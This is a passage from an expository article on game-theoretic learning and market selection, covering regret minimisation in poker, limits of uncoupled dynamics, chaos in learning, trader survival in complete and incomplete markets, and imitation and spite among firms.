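So the first player can gain at most $2e$ by switching from $\bar x$, and the same argument works for the second player. The average strategies therefore form an equilibrium to within $2e$, and each has an exploitability of at most $2e$. The proof only works for zero-sum games because it uses the same number $u$ for one player's winnings and the other's losses.

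The theorem covers only the averages. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) notes in its review of earlier work that averages can converge while play itself is periodic, divergent or chaotic. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a similar case, the El Farol bar problem, in which each person wants to go to a bar only if less than, say, 60% of the population goes. In simulations, mean attendance converges to 60%, but attendance keeps fluctuating from day to day. A learner whose average strategy converges but whose play does not can be easy to exploit at any given moment. To benefit from the theorem, it has to record its average strategy and play that.

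### Regret in poker

Poker programs do play the average. A poker strategy has to specify an action for every combination of cards and bets a player might see, so there are too many strategies to keep a regret for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method developed by Zinkevich and colleagues, instead keeps separate regrets at each decision point.

At each decision point, the program calculates what each action would have earned if the player had deliberately played to get there. It weights the result by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would have let the player reach that point, then applies regret matching there separately. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at all the decision points. When two copies of the program play each other repeatedly, their average strategies therefore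 approach equilibrium.

Two-player limit Texas hold'em has just under $10^{18}$ states. Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands together to reduce this to about $1.65 \times 10^{12}$, roughly a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. They ran two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors. In the simplified game, a perfect opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, while a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. In the full game, an opponent who distinguishes between hands that the program treats as the same could win more than 2.2 thousandths.

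### Rules that must sometimes fail

Regret matching and fictitious play are uncoupled, meaning that a player's adjustments depend on that player's own payoffs and on what others do, but not on the others' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied uncoupled rules that are smooth, deterministic and responsive only to the current state of play. They proved that no such rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The theorem requires small disturbances near the equilibrium to die out at an exponential rate.

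One of their examples has three players who each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In equilibrium, all three choose heads half the time. If player 1 chooses heads 51% of the time while the others stay at 50%, they are not in equilibrium, because player 3 could exploit the bias. But a slight change to player 3's payoffs would make this an equilibrium, and a learning rule that converges to equilibrium would then have to leave player 1 at 51%. Player 1's rule doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, so it must leave player 1 at 51% in the original game too. The same reasoning applies to the other two players. Because no player corrects their own deviation, some small disturbances must grow, so the equilibrium is unstable.

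Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players following an uncoupled rule can find a pure equilibrium with probability 1, whenever one exists, if they experiment at random and remember the last two rounds. Other uncoupled rules converge in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's.

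Milionis and colleagues allow the learning rule to use every player's payoffs and still find a game where it can fail. The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop in the space of strategies. A rule that carried every starting point continuously to the loop would have to collapse a solid shape onto a ring without tearing it, which is impossible. So every continuous, deterministic rule without memory fails to reach equilibrium from some starting points.

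The loop depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs, which almost no game has. However, Milionis and colleagues found a family of games without them in which no rule of this kind converges even to approximate equilibria. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this result holds for approximation errors up to about 0.09.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the original theorem requires convergence to be uniform across the whole loop. Under an ordinary definition of convergence, the trivial rule of picking an equilibrium and moving straight towards it works in every game. But the players must first find an equilibrium, and computer scientists know of no efficient way to do that.

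Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether any convergent rule can be efficient at each step, even if it takes exponentially many steps to arrive. They conjecture that such a rule exists only if P = PPAD, which would mean that Nash equilibria are easy to compute. (P is the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently, and finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD.) They proved three partial results:

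- If each step of the straight-line rule is efficient to compute, then P = PPAD.
- If each step of a second, more elaborate family of rules is efficient to compute, then NP = RP, which would give efficient randomised algorithms for a vast range of hard problems.
- If any efficient rule comes with an efficiently computable measure of progress towards equilibrium, then PPAD = CLS, a class of problems that searches with such a measure can solve.

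Most complexity theorists expect all three equalities to be false. The general conjecture remains open, and Biggar and colleagues show that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

### Chaos in simulated learning

The impossibility theorems concern carefully chosen games, so they don't show how often learning fails. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated two reinforcement learners playing rock-paper-scissors. When both players scored zero for a tie, play followed regular orbits around the equilibrium. When one player scored 0.25 for a tie and the other scored −0.25, play was chaotic from three of five starting points. With tie scores of 0.5 and −0.5, it was chaotic from four.

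On average, both learners earned exactly what they would have earned in equilibrium, though with larger swings. Sato and colleagues argue that chaos may protect a learner because chaotic play is hard to predict, whereas an opponent with a crude ability to extrapolate can exploit play that follows a regular orbit. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either in equilibrium or in chaos.

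Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied larger games with 50 moves per player and random payoffs. In their model, a player keeps a score for each move. Every round, the player reduces all scores by a fraction $\alpha$, then adds to each score what that move would have earned. The probability of choosing a move rises exponentially with its score, at rate $\beta$.

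Play tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short. When memories were long and the players' interests were less opposed, play often cycled or became chaotic. In the most extreme example, the probability of a move could drop as low as $10^{-72}$ and later surge until the player used that move most of the time. Total payoffs also alternated between quiet periods and bursts of large changes, as prices do in financial markets.

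Play in this model can settle somewhere other than a Nash equilibrium. Once scores stop changing, each move's score equals its payoff divided by $\alpha$, so a move that earns $d$ less than another is less likely by a factor of $e^{\beta d/\alpha}$. If memory is short, this factor is small, and players keep using bad moves. Forgetting stabilises play partly by pushing players towards choosing all moves equally often.

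Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to more than two players. As the number of players grows, the range of settings in which learning reliably reaches a single resting point shrinks toward zero.

### When simple rules find equilibrium

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. It studies a rule called best response with inertia. In each round, every player either repeats their last move or, with some fixed probability, switches to a best response to the others' last moves. The inertia matters because two people in a corridor who always step aside at the same moment will keep blocking each other. If sometimes only one of them moves, they get past.

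Johnston and colleagues considered games that have a pure equilibrium and in which players are never indifferent between two of their own actions. They proved that if there are many more players than actions per player, this rule reaches a pure equilibrium and stays there in all but an exponentially small fraction of these games. In a typical large game, many best responses lead into and out of each combination of actions, so a series of best responses can lead from almost any combination to almost any other. The exceptions include games with a closed cycle in which only one player at a time wants to switch actions.

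This is consistent with the findings on chaos. Sanders and colleagues' learners adjust probabilities smoothly and deterministically, and their calculations assume a very large number of actions. Johnston and colleagues' players jump at random between definite moves until they reach a combination of moves that nobody wants to leave. About 37% of large random games have no such combination. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the search takes, and with 50 players and two actions each there are about $10^{15}$ combinations.

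### Teaching a learner

All these results assume that everyone follows the learning rule. A player who knows how an opponent learns may do better by steering what the opponent learns. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) gives an example based on two competing firms. The table lists the row firm's payoff first.

| | Rival: low output | Rival: normal output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
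| High output | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

High output is strictly dominated for the row firm, and in the only equilibrium both firms choose normal output and earn 13. Suppose the rival uses an uncoupled rule that finds the equilibrium in every game. The row firm can behave as it would if high output were its dominant strategy. The rival's rule doesn't use the row firm's payoffs, so it responds as it would in that case and settles on low output, the best response to high output. The row firm then earns 15 with a dominated strategy, while the rival earns 7.

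Low regret does not protect the rival from a firm that always chooses high output. The rival's best fixed action is then low output, so it has no regret if it chooses that, even though it earns barely half its equilibrium payoff. Regret is calculated with the opponent's past moves held fixed, so it leaves out how the opponent would have reacted to different behaviour. This does less harm in a two-player zero-sum game, because a learner with vanishing regret earns at least the value of the game in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

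Schipper proved that, across two-player games with a pure equilibrium, a player whose opponent uses an uncoupled learning rule that always finds equilibrium can earn more on average by teaching the opponent than by adopting the same rule. Such a rule is therefore not a best response to itself, so it fails a basic requirement for evolutionary stability. The conclusion does not hold in some narrower classes of games, such as those in which one outcome is best for every player.

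People sometimes teach this way. Schipper describes an experiment in which human subjects played a similar output game against a computer that always chose the best response to the previous round. One subject led the computer through a repeating cycle of four output levels instead of settling at the equilibrium.

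## Do markets favour traders who judge correctly?

A trader's influence on prices depends largely on wealth. If traders who judge correctly win money from those who don't, a market can come to price things accurately even if most of the original traders judged badly. Economists have proved that this happens when traders can bet on every event, are equally patient and trade in an economy with limited total resources. Without these conditions, traders with mistaken beliefs can survive or even end up with most of the wealth.

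### The "as if" argument

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit, and critics have long objected that managers lack the information to do so. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argued that economists could predict the behaviour of firms even if managers acted at random. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving the next day. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the people still driving would be on that road instead, even if every traveller had picked the same route as before.

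The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Even if no business owner changes how many people they employ in response, firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive and the average firm ends up using less labour. Alchian then added some purposeful behaviour to the model, in which imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection.

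In Alchian's account, firms can survive without maximising profits, as long as their profits are positive. They only have to do better than their competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. A firm can also get ahead by harming its rivals. Long survival doesn't prove skill, since it can also come from luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

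Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. He argued that firms prosper and expand if they happen to act as an informed profit-maximiser would, while other firms lose resources, so economists may assume that firms behave *as if* they maximised their expected returns. Alchian's version predicts how a population of firms will shift when conditions change, whereas Friedman's predicts what the surviving firms do. Friedman's prediction requires that some firms have tried something close to the best option and that selection has had time to work.

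Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should build their theories on selection itself, since it leads to profit maximisation only in certain circumstances. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes two later models that support this objection. In one, only profit-maximising firms survive, but the resulting economy is inefficient, contrary to what the standard theory of such firms would suggest. In the other, by Dutta and Radner, firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail eventually, while firms that follow some other rules have a chance of lasting forever.

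Friedman's argument also holds only if profits lead to growth and whatever earned the profits persists. A firm that chose well by luck may grow and then choose badly the next year. In 1971 Sidney Winter tried to make the argument precise with a model of how firms innovate, grow and go out of business.

### Betting on beliefs

Some economists applied the same idea to financial markets. Paul Cootner wrote in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more weight and bring prices closer to true values. (People often credit this argument to Friedman, wrongly according to Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*.)

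The argument is easiest to test in a complete market, where traders can bet separately on every possible event at every date. The simplest such bets are Arrow securities, each paying one unit if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening each period. One trader believes the chance is 60% and another believes it is 50%. They trade two Arrow securities, one that pays 1 if the event happens and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. Each trader starts with 100 and divides it between the securities in proportion to their beliefs, as a trader with logarithmic utility would. The accurate trader puts 60 on the event and 40 against it, while the other puts 50 on each side. Prices adjust until supply equals demand, so the security that pays if the event happens costs 0.55, the average of the two beliefs weighted by wealth.

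| | Accurate trader | Other trader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 109.1 | 90.9 | 1.2 |
| Event does not happen | 88.9 | 111.1 | 0.8 |

If both reinvest everything, the ratio of their wealth is multiplied by 1.2 or 0.8 every period. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

$$0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.0201$$

At this rate, two traders who start with equal wealth reach a ratio of 99 to 1 in about 228 periods, and the price of the claim rises to 0.599. Because selection is this slow, luck matters a lot. The trader with the wrong belief is ahead 37% of the time after ten periods and about 6% of the time after 228.

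The traders' wealth shares change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. A statistician who initially gives each belief a probability of one half, and updates after every period, would always assign the event a probability equal to the market price. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, points out that the shares also follow a version of the replicator dynamic, in which each belief is treated as a strategy and its payoff is the probability it gave to what happened. This doesn't require any trader to imitate another or change their mind.

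### Who survives in a complete market

In 2000, Alvaro Sandroni proved a general version of this result for one class of economies, and Blume and Easley extended it in 2006. Their proofs don't need logarithmic utility. In a complete market, each trader buys claims until no exchange between dates or events would be an improvement. For any two traders $i$ and $j$, this implies that after $t$ periods

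$$\frac{u_i'(c_i)}{u_j'(c_j)} = \kappa\left(\frac{\beta_j}{\beta_i}\right)^{t}\frac{p_j}{p_i}$$

Here $u'(c)$ is marginal utility, the value a trader gets from slightly more consumption. The discount factor $\beta$ measures patience, $p$ is the probability the trader assigned in advance to the events that happened, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on starting wealth.

If the traders are equally patient and $j$ has correct beliefs while $i$ keeps making errors of the same size, then $p_j/p_i$ grows without limit. Trader $j$'s marginal utility can't fall to zero, because limited total resources cap $j$'s consumption. Trader $i$'s marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, so $i$'s consumption shrinks towards zero. Attitudes to risk affect how quickly this happens but not the outcome.

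Patience does affect the outcome. Blume and Easley combine it with accuracy in a survival index,

$$s_i = \ln\beta_i - \sum_k \rho_k \ln\frac{\rho_k}{\rho_{i,k}}$$

where $\rho_k$ is the true probability of event $k$ and $\rho_{i,k}$ is the probability that trader $i$ gives it. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler distance, is zero for correct beliefs and 0.0201 for the trader who believes 50%. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes.

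Suppose that the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the inaccurate trader 0.98. With logarithmic utility, they save 95% and 98% of their wealth each period, and their indices are −0.0513 and −0.0403. The inaccurate trader's higher saving rate outweighs its error of ten percentage points in judgement, so it holds 99% of the wealth after about 420 periods, and the price approaches 0.5.

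Even among equally patient traders, selection can make prices less accurate if nobody is right. Suppose the true probability of an event is 60%, and one trader believes it is 50% while the other believes it is 65%. Their distances from the truth are 0.0201 and 0.0054, so the second trader wins and the price converges to 0.65. If they start with equal wealth, the price starts at 0.575, which is closer to the truth because their errors partly cancel. If two beliefs are equally wrong, such as 40% and 60% when the truth is 50%, neither trader wins for good and the price keeps swinging between them.

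Traders who learn can also lose to other learners. Blume and Easley compare Bayesian traders who all eventually learn the truth but whose models have different numbers of unknown quantities. Those with more to estimate learn more slowly. With logarithmic utility, each extra unknown divides a trader's relative wealth by roughly $\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ periods, which is enough to drive them out of the market.

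All of this assumes that traders cannot affect the events they bet on, but Norman gives an example in which they can. One trader thinks an event has a 60% chance and the other 40%. Its actual chance is 60% when the overall market odds favour it and 40% when they are against it. The richer trader is then right, and early luck can decide which belief becomes true.

### When traders cannot bet against a mistake

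In an incomplete market, an accurate trader may be unable to profit from someone else's error. In an example from Blume and Easley, the only investment is an asset that doubles in value each period. One trader expects this, while an optimist expects the asset to triple. Both save more when they expect a higher return, so the optimist saves more. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the accurate trader has less than 2% of the total.

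The accurate trader loses ground because he saves the amount that is right for someone with correct beliefs. If there were separate claims on the good and bad returns, he could sell the optimist claims on an event that would never happen. Blume and Easley report that adding such claims makes the optimist vanish in a similar but more complicated example. Real markets do not offer bets on everything, so this exception is probably the most relevant in practice.

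### Noise traders and luck

Noise traders treat worthless signals as information. In 1991, Bradford De Long and three colleagues argued that such traders could survive if they underestimated risk. They would hold more of the risky assets than informed traders and earn higher returns on average. Most noise traders would fall behind, but a few would do well enough to raise the group's share of wealth.

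Blume and Easley reply with a simpler model in which each trader bets on a separate coin, and money placed on the correct side doubles. Suppose the coins land heads 60% of the time. An informed trader puts 60% of their wealth on heads and 40% on tails, while a noise trader who believes the chance of heads is 90% puts 90% on heads and 10% on tails.

| | After heads | After tails | Average growth in wealth | Average change in log wealth |
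|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed trader | × 1.2 | × 0.8 | 4% | +0.020 |
| Noise trader | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | 16% | −0.291 |

The noise traders have the higher average return, but a typical noise trader loses about a quarter of their wealth each round. With infinitely many of them, there would always be enough lucky ones for the group's total wealth to grow by 16% a round. In any finite group, there are eventually too few lucky traders to sustain that growth, and the informed traders end up with nearly all the wealth. Blume and Easley therefore dismiss the calculation with infinitely many traders as a mathematical artefact. That seems slightly too strong, because with a million noise traders the group's wealth would grow in line with its average return for roughly 50 rounds.

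*Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!* (Massari, 2014) studies infinitely many traders for a similar reason. In a large market, there may not be enough time to single out the best of many similar strategies. One group of traders has fixed beliefs about the chance of an event, and together their beliefs cover every value from 0 to 1. Traders in the other group start by treating all these values as equally likely and update by Bayes' rule. Suppose the event's true chance was drawn at random before trading began, with every value equally likely. The learners then have exactly the right beliefs given what anyone could know, but some of the fixed traders happened to start very close to the value that was drawn.

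Which group survives depends on relative risk aversion, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%. Fixed traders think that prices are wrong and expect to profit from this. If relative risk aversion is below 1, this expectation leads them to save more than the learners, who vanish. If it is above 1, the fixed traders save less and vanish themselves. Both groups survive if it is exactly 1, as with logarithmic utility. Prices become accurate in all three cases, but when the learners vanish, this is because the surviving fixed traders guessed well.

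Correct judgement can also be dangerous when everyone who has it makes the same choice. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) models entrepreneurs who repeatedly choose between two technologies and go out of business if they choose the wrong one. If technology A is right 90% of the time, rational entrepreneurs always choose it, and they all fail together the first time it is wrong. Their chance of lasting 50 periods is about 0.5%. Entrepreneurs who choose A only 90% of the time are individually more likely to fail in any period, but some of them survive whichever technology is right. Lo and Zhao's lineage that always bets on the more likely state faces a similar problem.

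Kuhle's result has the same weakness as the argument for noise traders, since it assumes an inexhaustible supply of entrepreneurs. Without new entrants, a million who pick A 90% of the time would typically all be gone after a little over 40 periods. The model also forces each entrepreneur to stake everything on one technology. In the complete market above, the accurate trader always keeps 40% of their wealth on the less likely outcome and so is never wiped out. (Kuhle also considers investors who hold many assets, but they still share the risk that the whole market falls.)

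### Influence without survival

Economists cared about survival mainly because they assumed that traders with little wealth could not affect prices. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) showed that this assumption is false. In its model, a stock pays a single dividend at a distant final date, which is the only time traders consume. The expected dividend grows by 12% per period, but a pessimist thinks it shrinks by about 1%. With logarithmic utility, the pessimist's share of wealth falls towards zero.

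The pessimist spends their little remaining wealth on claims that pay out if the economy collapses. A collapse is very unlikely, but it would make consumption so scarce that everyone would value it highly. Claims on such extreme events therefore make up a large part of the stock's price, and the pessimist's demand for them changes that price. In an example with 400 periods, the accurate trader almost certainly has nearly all the wealth by period 100. Yet over a wide range of outcomes, the volatility of the stock's returns is about 0.90, compared with 0.18 if either trader were alone in the market. As the horizon grows longer, a pessimist like this one has influence for the first third of it.

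This model leaves open how general the effect is, because nobody in it consumes before the final date. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) studies a complete market in which traders consume throughout. Its two traders are equally patient and have the same utility function, but differ in their beliefs. If either total resources or relative risk aversion has an upper limit, the less accurate trader vanishes and loses all influence on the prices of Arrow securities. If neither has an upper limit, the less accurate trader may survive, or may vanish and still affect prices.

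This is because disagreement widens the gap between the two traders' marginal utilities, as in the equation above, but the effect on their consumption depends on risk aversion. If risk aversion keeps rising as consumption grows, even an enormous gap in marginal utility may correspond to a small gap in consumption. Many standard models hold relative risk aversion constant, so they satisfy the condition automatically and cannot show how much depends on it.

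### Markets with random traders

A market can also produce good results without selecting anyone. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random offers. The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers announce prices publicly and trade as soon as a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer had a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. A "budget constraint" prevented buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking for less than their cost, but offers were otherwise random. These "zero-intelligence" traders achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

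Suppose two buyers value a good at 10 and 6, and two sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of 3 and 8. The best outcome is that only the first buyer and first seller trade, for a gain of 7. If the first buyer instead trades with the second seller, and the second buyer with the first seller, the gains are 2 and 3. That total of 5 is 71% of the possible gain, and it is the worst outcome as long as trading continues until no profitable trade remains. Random bidding also favours the better match, because buyers with high values tend to bid more and sellers with low costs tend to ask for less.

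High efficiency is therefore weak evidence that traders are skilled, because random traders who refuse to lose money would achieve it too. By the standards in the first section, these random traders have almost no strategic competence. They avoid losses, but they don't model other traders or try to get a good price.

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat argue that Gode and Sunder attributed too much of the market's efficiency to the auction rules. A real budget constraint stops buyers from bidding more money than they have, but not from paying more than a good is worth to them. No auctioneer could enforce a rule against such bids without knowing every buyer's private value. Gode and Sunder's restriction against them is therefore a form of rationality built into the traders, and random traders without it did not reach efficient outcomes. Hurwicz, Radner and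 Reiter had already proved in 1975 that random proposals lead to an efficient outcome in a wide class of economies if everyone rejects trades that would make them worse off.

Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim that prices converge. In the example with two buyers and two sellers, the competitive price lies between 6 and 8, but random traders might make the best trade at any price from 3 to 10. In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for zero-intelligence traders and 1.70 for people.

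Stable prices are therefore better evidence of skill than efficiency is, though traders don't need much skill to produce them. Gjerstad and Shachat report a median of 1.74 for simulated traders that use past offers and trades to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, then choose the price with the highest expected gain.

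## Does outlasting rivals require maximising one's own payoff?

A firm can outlast its rivals without maximising its own profit, as long as it reduces their profits by more than its own. Suppose it can give up 1 of its own profit to destroy 10 of one rival's. If that rival is its only competitor, the firm gains 9 relative to it. If the firm has 100 competitors, their average profit falls by only 0.1, so the firm loses 0.9 relative to the average. Selection on rank therefore rewards spite (accepting a loss to impose one on someone else) mainly when there are few competitors. The replicator dynamic leaves this effect out because it assumes a population so large that harming one member doesn't change the average.

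### Spite in a duopoly

A firm with market power can harm all its competitors by pushing down the price. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used this to dispute Friedman's claim that the surviving firms are those that act like profit-maximisers. Suppose two firms make the same good at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output, but never below zero.

| Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
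|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 60 and 40 | 20 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 60 and 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 and 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |

If a firm's rival produces $q$, its most profitable output is $(120 - q)/2$, so in the Nash equilibrium both produce 40 and earn 1,600. A firm that moves to 60 cuts its own profit to 1,200, but its rival's drops to 800, so it pulls ahead. If the rival also moves to 60, neither earns anything. A firm that then cuts back falls behind. Its best response, producing 30, raises its own profit from 0 to 900 but its rival's from 0 to 1,800.

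As long as the price is above zero, firm 1's lead is

$$(q_1 - q_2)(120 - q_1 - q_2) = (120q_1 - q_1^2) - (120q_2 - q_2^2)$$

Firm 1's output appears only in the first bracket on the right, which is largest when that output is 60. A firm that cares only about being ahead should therefore produce 60 whatever its rival does. The conflict between profit and rank shrinks as the number of firms grows. In equilibrium, each of $n$ firms produces $120/(n+1)$, and the price falls to zero if each produces $120/n$. These outputs are 40 and 60 for two firms, but 1.19 and 1.20 for a hundred.

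Schaffer's spiteful firm is more likely to survive than its competitors, but less likely to survive than it would be if it maximised profit. How much this advantage over competitors helps depends on what drives firms out of business. Suppose each firm also has to pay a fixed cost of 1,000. A firm that raises its output from 40 to 60 can still pay it, but its rival can't. Once the rival has gone, the firm is a monopolist, and 60 is also its most profitable output, bringing in 3,600 before the fixed cost. But if both firms raise their output to 60, both go bankrupt.

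A strategy passes Schaffer's test for stability if, when everyone uses it, nobody who deviates alone earns more than the others. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2006), in *Economic Darwinism*, showed that selection can produce such strategies even if nobody copies success. The behaviour with the lowest payoff only has to be replaced occasionally by a random one, as when a company fires a manager and hires one with different ideas. The paper also found that the results are typically less efficient than Nash equilibrium. Compared with equilibrium, players do even more of activities that harm the others, as output does here, and even less of activities that help them.

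### Copying the most successful firm

Firms can end up at zero profit without trying to harm each other. In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997), some firms get a chance to change their output each round, and they copy whichever firm earned the most in the previous round. Occasionally, a firm picks an output at random instead. As these random choices become rarer, the firms spend almost all their time at the competitive output, where the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. In the duopoly above, each firm produces 60 at that point.

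A single mistake is enough to move both firms from producing 40 to producing 60. If one happens to try 60 while the other stays at 40, it earns 1,200 to its rival's 800, and the rival copies it. A mistake in the other direction does not spread. A firm that drops from 60 to 40 raises its own profit from 0 to 800, but it goes back to 60 because its rival earns 1,200 and firms that follow this rule compare their profits only with each other's, not with their own past profits.

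*Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory* (Alós-Ferrer, 2001) shows that firms that also remember earlier profits can end up at any output between the Nash and competitive levels. A firm that has just raised its output from 40 to 60 remembers earning 1,600 at 40, which is more than either firm earns now, so it moves back. Schipper (2001) proved in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that, without memory, the competitive result also holds for a wider class of games, including the use of a shared resource and contests in which players spend money to win a prize.

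Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, tested whether it matters whom people copy. In their experiment, 162 participants in Bonn played 60 rounds in groups of three, with new groups every round. The price was again 120 minus total output, and there were no costs. Each player chose among five actions, which stood for outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40. If all three chose 20, they maximised their joint profit and earned 1,200 each. They earned 900 each at the Nash equilibrium, where all three chose 30, and nothing if all three chose 40. Participants did not know any of this, but after each round they saw their own profit, along with the actions and profits of their competitors, of players in the same role in other groups, or of both.

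Among direct competitors, whoever produces the most earns the most, so copying the winner leads to the competitive output. Players in other groups face different opponents, so the most successful are those who responded well to their own competitors. Copying them leads to Nash equilibrium. The table compares average profits in the last 30 rounds with those of simulated imitators that chose at random a fifth of the time.

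| Whose results participants saw | Predicted output | Simulated profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in other groups | 30 | 855 | 805 |
| Both | 30, 36 or 40 | 591 | 691 |
| Their competitors | 40 | 205 | 605 |

The order is as predicted, but participants who saw only their competitors earned about three times as much as the simulated imitators. Imitation explains only part of these participants' behaviour. They chose the previous round's most successful visible action 41% of the time, and only about a tenth of all participants behaved almost entirely like imitators.

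In *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) proved that even a tiny difference in fixed costs can overturn Vega-Redondo's prediction if firms can adjust output in small enough steps. The firm with lower costs can move away from the competitive output and still earn the most, so the others follow it. In simulations, such an advantage raised profits by more than 35%. But in an experiment, giving one participant in each group of three an undisclosed bonus of 50 points a round hardly changed behaviour. Profits excluding the bonus were 42% below the Nash level, compared with 40% in groups without a bonus, and the competitive output was the most common choice in both.

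These experiments may have been too short to show what people eventually learn. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran 1,200 rounds of four seconds each in a market with a different demand curve. With two firms, the competitive output was 6 and the Nash output was 3. Median output fell from 4.5 in the first 50 rounds to 0.3 in the last 400, close to the level that maximised joint profit. Participants had largely stopped copying the more profitable firm and were matching each other's output, so anyone who expanded soon lost the benefit. In groups of three, the median fell from 3.5 to 2.1, below the Nash output of 2.7.

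Imitators can also beat more sophisticated firms. In *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, Schipper (2005) proved that firms that copy the most profitable firm earn more in the long run than firms in the same market that choose a best response to the others' last outputs. If an imitator produces 60, a best-responder cuts its output to 30, much as the rival did in the earlier example of teaching a learner. The imitator then earns more than in equilibrium and keeps producing 60, since no other firm is doing better. This advantage comes from the rival cutting its output, so it doesn't depend on having few competitors.

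### What selection makes agents want

People seldom inherit a fixed course of action. They choose according to their preferences, so selection may act on those preferences. Güth and Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992 to study this. *When will payoff maximization survive?* (Güth and Peleg, 2001) describes the approach in two steps. The analyst first works out how players with each combination of preferences would play the game. The analyst then calculates what the players earn in material terms, such as money or offspring, and treats the preferences as competing strategies, with material payoff determining which ones spread.

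*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) gives an example in which two people fish in the same lake. Someone who puts in effort $x$ while the other puts in $y$ earns $(10 - y/2)x - x^2$. Two payoff maximisers each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. Suppose a rare newcomer wants to maximise their own payoff minus half of the other person's, and the other person can see this. The newcomer chooses an effort of 4.52, and the payoff maximiser cuts back to 3.87 because there are fewer fish left. The newcomer earns 16.02, so spite begins to spread, even though the population is infinitely large.

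It doesn't take over completely, because two such people earn only 14.8 each when they meet. If the weight on the other person's payoff can vary, the stable weight is −1/5, and everyone earns 15.6. Here, one person's effort lowers the other's return. If it raised that return by the same amount, the stable weight would be +1/3. Mild altruism would then be an advantage, because working harder would encourage the other person to work harder too.

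Güth and Peleg show why visible preferences make payoff maximisation so vulnerable. Let $m$ measure how far a player's preferences depart from payoff maximisation, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strategies that the player and the opponent choose as a result, and let $H$ be the player's material payoff. A small change in $m$ changes the payoff by

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial s_1}\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial m} + \frac{\partial H}{\partial s_2}\frac{\partial s_2}{\partial m}$$

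For a payoff maximiser, the first term is zero, since a tiny deviation from the best choice costs almost nothing. The second term is zero only if the opponent's behaviour doesn't affect the player's payoff, or if the player's preferences don't affect the opponent's behaviour. Otherwise, some small departure from payoff maximisation pays. (The argument assumes smooth payoffs and a single equilibrium for each pair of preferences.)

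### Hidden and faked commitments

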